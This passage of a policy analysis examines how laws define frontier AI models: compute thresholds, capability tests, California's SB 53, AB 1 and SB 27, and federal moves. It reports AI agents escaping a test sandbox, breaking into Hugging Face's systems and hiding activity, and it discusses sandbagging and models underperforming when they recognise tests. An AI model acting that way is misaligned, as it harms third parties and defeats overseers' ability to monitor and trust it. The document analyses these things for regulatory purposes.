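*Practical Principles* would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society from the compute count, to avoid discouraging safety research. The aim is good, but much of the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it better at following instructions, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to call such work safety training. The paper's most useful principle is probably that reports should be itemized. A regulator with an itemized report can apply its own counting rule and change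 it later without asking for new data.

Fine-tuning after release can also produce many slightly different versions of one base model. *Practical Principles* suggests that lawmakers may prefer to regulate developers or "model families" for this reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion because they are concerned with how companies behave.

### Has any model passed 10^26 operations?

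Outsiders can do little to settle whether a model meets California's compute threshold, and their public claims conflict. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current foundation model meets the threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3, released seven months before California passed the law, with 4.6×10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

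Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8×10^25 operations in training, according to its published details. That is less than a factor of three below the threshold, so "several orders of magnitude" is wrong. Brookings also estimates that the law already covers five to eight companies. This could be true even if no finished model exceeds 10^26, because the law also covers developers that have started training one, but it is hard to reconcile with a threshold several orders of magnitude above existing models.

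Epoch AI is probably right that Grok 3 crossed the 10^26 threshold. Its estimate, which it labels "high-precision", could be four times too large and Grok 3 would still be above the threshold. But the estimate rests on training time, available hardware, and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) also reports that some models may have crossed 10^26, but it relies on Epoch AI, so it is not independent confirmation.

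Other models are much closer to the threshold. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models whose compute is known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4×10^25. An error of average size in either direction would put the true figure between 2.9×10^25 and 1.4×10^26, so the estimate is too imprecise to determine whether GPT-4.5 is a frontier model under California's law. Epoch AI's 2025 list has 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out.

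The computing power used to train GPT-4 remains uncertain even with leaked data. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggests that OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Running at peak speed for 95 days, those chips would perform 6.4×10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1×10^25, implies that OpenAI used a third of that capacity. If it used 50 percent, as the European Commission assumes in its examples, the total would be 3.2×10^25. OpenAI knows the true figure, and a regulator could get it by using a legal power to demand documents, which researchers don't have.

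### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Testers start with a harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and identify the steps an attacker would find hard. They then write tasks that stand in for those steps, such as finding a planted flaw in a practice system. For biological weapons, they have to use questions or harmless laboratory work instead. They give the model suitable tools, instructions and time, and let it try repeatedly. They then compare its results with those of experts, or compare novices who use the model with novices who don't.

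Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. A test score is a lower bound mainly because elicitation may fall short. A model that succeeds can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may mean only that the testers asked badly. Erben and colleagues note that scores depend on the wording of the prompt, the context and the way the model reasons. Further training can matter even more, as OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1 showed, so a regulator would have learned little from tests of GPT-4o about what someone could soon build from it.

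A capability test can also miss an ability by chance. A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time will fail 20 attempts in a row about 36 percent of the time, and testers may conclude that it lacks the ability. Someone who can try 100 times has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent and the person can recognize a correct result. Testers can run more attempts, but this soon becomes expensive for long tasks that need expert graders.

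Test results also come too late for some duties. Developers can test unfinished versions of a model, but some abilities may appear late in training or only after reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal that regulators require developers to predict test results before the main training run. If the predictions turned out badly wrong, that would show the developer did not understand what it was building, and the regulator could impose stricter conditions. Predictions would provide some early evidence, but they are a weak basis for deciding which models a law covers.

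### Saturated tests and models that recognize them

A benchmark is saturated when most strong models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI describes how benchmark scores rise with compute using an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the top. Suppose that ten times as much compute raises the score from 50 to 90 percent. On a standard S-shaped curve, the next tenfold increase raises it to 98.8 percent and the one after that to 99.9 percent. On a test of 200 questions, the last two scores differ by about two questions, a gap that a few mistakes in the answer key could hide.

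When the leading models all score near the maximum on a test, the test can no longer rank them. This saturation is a bigger problem for relative definitions, such as the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, than for laws that name a fixed danger. If every new model passes a good test of that danger, perhaps the law should cover them all. However, tests that saturate early often measure textbook knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. Regulators would then have to write a harder test, and each new test would change the legal threshold for developers.

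A legal cut-off also gives developers a reason to want low test scores. They normally want high scores, which help to sell a model, but a high score on a cybersecurity test could bring legal duties. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could train or instruct a model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. They also warn that the model a regulator tests may not be the one that the public gets.

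The model may also behave differently during a test. Test scenarios are often artificial, and a capable model may recognize one from its setting or from similar examples in its training data. If it then responds more cautiously or performs below its ability, its score measures only its behavior under test. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. It casts much more doubt on a low score than on a high one, since a model cannot easily succeed at a task beyond its ability.

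Keeping the tests secret and changing them often would reduce both problems, but then a developer could not find out for itself whether the law applied to it. Another remedy is to combine many benchmarks into one score, as Erben and colleagues suggest. To lower that score deliberately, a developer would have to make the model worse at many tasks, including those that customers pay for. But a combined score is better evidence of general ability than of a specific danger, so it would suit the EU's definition better than a law about weapons.

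### What companies mean by a capability threshold

Leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of such developers, and its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the kinds of threshold these frameworks could use. A risk threshold would limit the estimated probability and size of a harm, as aviation regulators do for crashes, but AI companies lack the historical data to estimate either. The Forum, like Heim and Koessler, regards a compute threshold as only a first filter. Most companies have therefore chosen capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would create unacceptable risk without further safeguards. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

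Meta's 2025 framework instead started from outcomes the company considers intolerable and based its assessment on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them. This takes more account of what people could already do without the model, but it requires a judgment about attackers as well as a test of the model.

These thresholds determine what a company does next, such as adding security or delaying a release, but not whether it has a framework. The company writes the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. California's SB 53 mostly leaves this arrangement in place. It uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must publish a framework but, according to a California State Assembly analysis, sets no particular standards for what they disclose. Two companies could therefore set different thresholds for the same danger and both comply.

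*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes two ways a law could use a capability test. Legislators could use the score to decide which developers have duties, for example by requiring protective measures from any developer whose AI agents score highly on CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They could also make testing itself a duty, for example by requiring a group of developers to run CyBench and report the results.

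Mistakes in capability testing do more harm when the test decides whether a law covers a developer at all. If a poor test wrongly puts a developer outside the law, the regulator may never hear from that developer. If the developer is already covered, the regulator can see how it ran the test, ask for another, and compare the results with those of similar models. Capability tests are therefore better suited to setting duties for developers already identified by a simpler criterion. Even this use requires agreement on which tests are good enough. The EU requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", and Bommasani argues that scientists have no established process for agreeing on what that is.

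### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler's two-stage design uses compute records and capability tests where each is strongest. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must secure the weights and test the model. Depending on the test results, those precautions then lapse or stronger duties begin, such as limits on release.

The design's main weakness is that the compute threshold and the tests can each miss dangerous models, and these errors add up. If the threshold covered 80 percent of dangerous models and the tests identified 80 percent of those, the strongest duties would reach only 64 percent of dangerous models. A developer can also avoid those duties by using less compute or by getting a lower score on the tests. Nvidia had a similar choice under the 2022 chip rule, which covered only chips that met both of its conditions.

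A second way to select models for testing would help regulators reach those below the compute threshold. The European Commission can already designate a capable model below 10^25 operations. California has no equivalent, so the distilled model in the test cases, with 10^24 operations, would never reach testing there unless the legislature added one. A regulator could use this power when a model performs unusually well or after an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to databases. Such an incident is stronger evidence of an ability than most tests, but it is available only after the model has used that ability.

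The testing stage also needs people who can judge the results. Singer and colleagues conclude that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that new state legislation sets up certification for independent AI auditors, but the full registry does not have to operate until January 2029. The most demanding audits may take longer. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and monitoring for deliberate deception, and the scale's proposers do not yet consider that level feasible. Until then, a regulator would depend heavily on tests that developers run on their own models.

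Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A small staff could then examine each model properly. The second route would also become more important, since more of the capable models would be below the threshold.

Legislators also have to decide what happens when tests are inconclusive, which will be common because a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe. If stronger duties begin only once someone demonstrates a danger, developers benefit from weak tests. If precautions continue until the developer shows they are unnecessary, developers have a reason to pay for thorough tests, but some harmless models will stay restricted for a long time. The second rule is easier to justify for cheap precautions, such as securing the weights, than for a ban on release. A law could reasonably put the burden of proof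 on the developer for cheap precautions and on the regulator for a ban.

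## The 2026 incidents and the dispute over where to draw the line

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task with little human direction. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January, required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16 and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, but neither did so because of a duty under SB 53.

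### Why SB 53 did not apply

Two committees of the state Assembly held a joint hearing on August 10, which CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) transcribes. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, as the news site Mission Local recounts. "Threshold" could refer to the amount of training compute or to the seriousness of the incident, because the reporting duty has a condition of each kind. The incident must involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it must be one of these:

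- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

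The attack clearly does not fit any of the first three categories. Nobody was killed or hurt, and access to five datasets is far from the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that SB 53 associates with catastrophe. The attack would have fallen outside these categories however much compute had been used to train the models.

The last category is the closest fit, because an independent report found that the agents had hidden some of their activity. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That may be too generous to OpenAI, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. The state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but it would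 still have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gives a different explanation. According to IT之家, he said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so he may be right that they were below the threshold. But he also said Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, and his company was campaigning for a lower threshold at the time.

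Most of the other evidence suggests that the definition of an incident was the main obstacle. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. That bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it could have covered the attack only because it defined incidents differently. Its definition included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

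On August 21, OpenAI also proposed a change to the incident rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It said that SB 53 should cover models still in training or evaluation, and that developers should monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face closely fits that description.

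Under the state's reading of the law, lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would therefore not have been enough to require a report. Broadening the definition of an incident would have been enough if the models exceeded 10^26 operations. Otherwise, the legislature would have had to make both changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, still says it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents were reportable.

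The gap matters because SB 53 mostly asks companies for information. Singer and colleagues say the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and they want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A law with that purpose should probably set a low threshold for reporting, since a report takes little effort and serious cases are rare. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe is better suited to deciding when a developer has to take expensive precautions.

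### A lawsuit that needs no threshold

California did find laws that applied. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither law depends on training compute or on whether the defendant's product is AI. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up related profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

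OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it also supports a general reporting duty, which would show how often the problem occurs at other laboratories.

The suit supports Casey and Lemley's advice to regulate conduct instead of defining technologies. Broad laws against deception and nuisance applied to an event that the specialized AI law apparently did not cover. But such laws work slowly. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and a court must still decide whether a risk of this kind is a public nuisance. They also don't specify in advance what tests a developer should run or whom it should call when an agent escapes.

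### How Washington acted without a definition

Congress has not defined a frontier model for the purpose of safety duties, and in June 2026 the Trump administration acted without waiting for a definition. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration lifted the controls about three weeks later, ending what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) calls a standoff.

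Naming two products is the most precise way to define the order's scope. Nobody has to count operations or run a test to learn whether the order applies, and it does not burden any start-up by accident. Naming products also lets officials act on information that no drafter of a general definition anticipated.

Naming models in an order also has clear drawbacks. Before training the models, Anthropic had no threshold to check to find out whether the government would stop it from selling them. A competitor with an equally capable model had no duties under the order, and the government might need a new order to cover a successor with a new name. The European Commission, by contrast, has to consider published criteria when it designates a single model. Without such criteria, a company cannot easily tell whether officials have treated it the same as its rivals.

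Access shortly before release would also have come too late to prevent the July attack. According to KQED, the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. A model that can break out of a test is dangerous as soon as the developer tests it, which may be months before release. OpenAI's request to extend SB 53 to models in training reflects this risk.

### The federal dispute over 10^25

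A bipartisan group in Congress has circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would use the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. For three years after enactment, it would also override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, and the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

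There is a good case for the higher threshold. Developers already measure their compute against it under laws in California, New York and Illinois, and it covers almost no one except the companies with the largest training runs. But the three-year override makes it risky. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall about 23-fold before the override ended. During that time, no state could respond by lowering its own threshold for developers, so Congress would have to amend the law.

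Since June, Anthropic has recommended a federal threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. When it backed SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point. McCandlish's disclosure about the year's Claude models is the best evidence for lowering the threshold. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and considers that reasonable.

Anthropic deserves some credit for asking for rules on its own products, but it is giving up less than it seems. If it already has to publish a safety plan because of its largest model, the lower threshold would mostly add reports on more of its models, while a competitor that has never crossed 10^26 would have to set up its compliance from scratch.

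David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would reach start-ups. He would be right if the number of operations were the only test. At the prices Clark used in 2024, that many operations cost about $7 million in chip time, which many start-ups can raise, and the cost has been falling. But Anthropic's proposal also requires the developer to be large, and any sensible test of size would exempt a start-up that spends $7 million on a training run and has little other business.

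The two sides therefore disagree more about the entity test than about the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold adds more models from a few big companies if the entity test is strict, but brings in new companies, as Sacks fears, if the test is weak or absent. A threshold of 10^25 would also match the EU's, which developers that sell in Europe already have to check their models against, although the counting rules differ.

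### Leaving the definition to an agency or commission

The Center for Data Innovation would replace both numbers with a definition based on capabilities, which a federal agency would maintain. Such a definition could cover the efficiently trained models that McCandlish described and exempt large but mediocre ones.

In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, which shows a problem with relying on such a definition alone. If a law covered a model only after a test had shown that it could hack, the developer would have no duty to contain the model securely during that test. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it applies before the model exists.

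In California, a proposed ballot measure would leave the capability threshold to a commission. The text of one initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows how such a scheme can combine several kinds of definition. It lists six indicators of a company's scale:

- a market value above $10 billion, if AI is a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
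- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from products that use AI
- training with more than 10^26 operations, or a different number that a commission sets
- more than 500 employees working on AI

A separate "Frontier Capability Requirement" concerns the systems that the company develops or controls. Without it, the measure could treat a large bank like OpenAI. The bank might have 500 people working on AI and earn far more than $500 million from services that use it, yet never train a frontier model.

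A commission could keep both numbers up to date, but companies would not know which of them the law covered until the commission acted. Every revision would also give companies a reason to lobby the commission. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by writing an initial threshold into the law, as this initiative does for compute, and letting the commission change it later.

### California's November review

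On November 18, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a review that Governor Newsom had ordered. The agency consulted the emergency office and four outside experts, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) groups the recommendations as follows:

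- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

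None of these recommendations includes a computing-power threshold. The first refers to "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would include a two-person start-up that sells a spam filter. The recommendations mainly concern companies' obligations and do little to settle which companies would have them, so any bill based on them needs its own definition of scope.

The description of recursive self-improvement would also need to be more precise before it could go into a statute. Few companies are likely to remove people from the process entirely. If a model wrote all the code for its successor and an engineer approved the result with one click, the company could argue that there was human input. A legal definition would probably have to specify which tasks the model performs or what share of the research it does.

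Some of the recommendations, including baseline standards and a shutdown mechanism, resemble parts of SB 1047. Wiener responded to Governor Newsom's change of position with "Welcome to the team". Newsom still calls his veto of the bill "the right decision at the time", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

### AB 1 would lower the threshold and redefine incidents

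On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced 21 bills on AI. The bills include a moratorium on data centers and a proposal to add certain AI agents to the definition of "weapons of mass destruction". Two of them deal directly with the scope of frontier regulation, but the legislature cannot take up either until January.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the bill as SB 53 with real enforcement, evaluators inside the companies and a threshold of 10^25 operations. The table compares the bill with current law, drawing on Mowshowitz, Lost Coast Outpost and the bill's official page, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Bauer-Kahan, 2026).

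| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
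| Incidents like July's | Apparently not reportable | Reportable |
| Independent oversight | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |

The change in the second-to-last row would have made the most difference in July. Neither of the more widely discussed changes would have been enough alone. Lowering the compute threshold would not have changed the definition of an incident, and lowering the casualty figure would not have helped because the attack injured nobody.

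Reducing the casualty figure from 50 to one greatly stretches the meaning of "catastrophic". The change may be less drastic than it sounds if the bill keeps SB 53's other conditions, which require the harm to involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades control. Ordinary accidents with chatbots would then remain outside the definition. Developers would still find it much harder to rule out one serious injury than 50, so their risk assessments would have to cover many more scenarios.

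SB 53's revenue test misses start-ups that have billions in funding but no sales. AB 1's new test for large developers would cover them once they spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed the same kind of test with a threshold of $1 billion.

Sacks's objection is stronger against AB 1 than against Anthropic's proposal. Some of the bill's duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever it spends. A small company that trained one model with 1.1×10^25 operations could therefore have to report an incident within 24 hours, which is hard for a company with no one on duty at night. The legislature could solve this by giving small developers more time, without raising the compute threshold for everyone.

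The embedded evaluators would also help verify information that outsiders cannot check. With access to internal records, they could compare the company's training totals with its cloud and power bills and see how thoroughly it tested a model. However, they would work only at large developers, and the state would first have to find qualified people.

### SB 27 would regulate how developers use their computers

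Senator Josh Becker's Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go much further than SB 53 and AB 1 by limiting the computation itself. The other two use the number of operations to decide which companies have duties concerning plans, tests and reports. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two main restrictions in the bill, both due to start on April 1, 2027.

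One provision of the bill would cap the share of its computing power that a "very large frontier developer" may use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. A developer is very large if it has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research, including salaries, in the previous 12 months.

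The other restriction is a waiting period, whose length the bill also leaves blank. During this period, which starts when a developer last changes the weights of a model above 10^25 operations, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research. It could still train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. From July 2027, the emergency office could add other limits on the pace of progress or set a minimum share of compute for safety work.

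Becker argues that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. White quotes him in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* as saying that the "race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks". A law that binds all the leading developers could remove the penalty for caution, which voluntary promises have not done. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 for similar reasons, though he admits that a year ago, fear of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have kept him from supporting it.

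### What a cap on a share of compute would limit

A cap on a share works differently from a cap on a total. If R is the compute that a developer uses for research, N is the compute it uses for everything else, and c is the maximum share, the rule is:

R ≤ c × N / (1 − c)

A 50 percent cap allows research compute to equal all other compute, and a 25 percent cap allows up to a third as much. Under either cap, the permitted research compute grows in proportion to N, which for most developers is mainly the compute used to serve customers.

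Suppose the cap is 50 percent and a developer with 100,000 chips uses 60,000 of them for research. It could comply by moving 10,000 chips to customer service, or by buying 20,000 more chips for customers without slowing its research at all. A company with a popular chatbot could therefore do far more research than a rival with few customers, even if their models were equally dangerous. This seems a serious flaw in a law meant to slow the most capable developers, although chips are scarce enough that many companies would have to cut their research at first.

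How developers count operations would also matter, and Lifland and colleagues warn that the bill lets each developer choose its own method. Chips often work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At those speeds, if 50,000 chips did research with 16-bit numbers and another 50,000 served customers with 8-bit numbers, research would account for half the chips but only a third of the operations. SB 27 could require developers to multiply operations by their length in bits, as the 2022 chip export rule did. Counting chip-hours, weighted by the type of chip, might be simpler.

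Lifland and colleagues are most concerned that both restrictions exempt models trained with less than 10^25 operations. A developer could do its research with smaller models, and training methods are improving quickly enough to make that attractive. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold in six months. A model as capable as one that took 3×10^25 operations could then be trained with about 9.5×10^24. By the end of a six-month waiting period, the developer could already get everything the larger model offers from the new, exempt one.

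Lifland and colleagues would remove or revise the exemption. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. They also note that the definition of a very large developer counts only research spending on models above 10^25 operations, so a company could reduce its counted spending by moving work to smaller models. Start-ups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without a waiting period, and the developer might then obtain the results.

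Independent verification of developers' reports on their computing power would not begin until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would depend on figures from the companies whose research it was limiting.

Opponents can also argue that one state is the wrong place for such a rule. A developer that obeyed the cap could fall behind developers outside California's reach, including those in China. The Great American AI Act could also override the bill if Congress passed it as drafted. These are good reasons to prefer a national or international limit, and Lifland and colleagues value the bill mainly because it might allow time for one. Whether that justifies a state law depends on how soon one expects AI to take over AI research. Lifland and colleagues are at the pessimistic end, with forecasts for 2027.

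### The four test cases under the new proposals

Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would not change the result for any of the four test cases. It would affect only models whose compute falls between the two numbers, which apparently includes most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

| | Threshold of 10^26 | AB 1 | SB 27 | Capability definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's logistic regression | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
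| General-purpose model, 3×10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered if its developer is very large | Covered if tests show a listed ability |
| Distilled model, 10^24 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Covered if tests show a listed ability |
| Cluster of 100,000 chips | Outside | Outside | Restricted when a very large developer uses it for research | Outside |

The bank has no duties under any of these proposals, which is the right result for laws about catastrophic harm. It would be covered only if the November review's phrase "all AI companies" were read literally.

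AB 1 would mostly change the timing of the duties of the general-purpose model's developer. The developer would have to assess the model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. If the model attacked another company during a test, the developer would have to tell the state within 24 hours.

The distilled model took a tenth of the computing power needed to reach even the lower threshold. A very large developer that made such a model could use it for AI research during the larger model's waiting period, so SB 27 would give the developer a new reason to distill. An agency that applied a capability definition could cover the distilled model, but only if someone tested it. The federal government could also name the model in an order, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but officials would first have to know that the model was dangerous.

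Unlike the other proposals, SB 27 would restrict what developers do with the cluster's chips. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 put duties on the companies that provide computing power, while SB 53 put them only on developers. SB 27 also addresses developers, so an operator that rented all 100,000 chips to a very large developer would have no cap of its own, but its customer might have to use some of them for something other than research. In Montana, a state or local rule of this kind would have to pass the strict test in the Right to Compute Act, and the gaps for small models would make it hard to defend as narrowly tailored.
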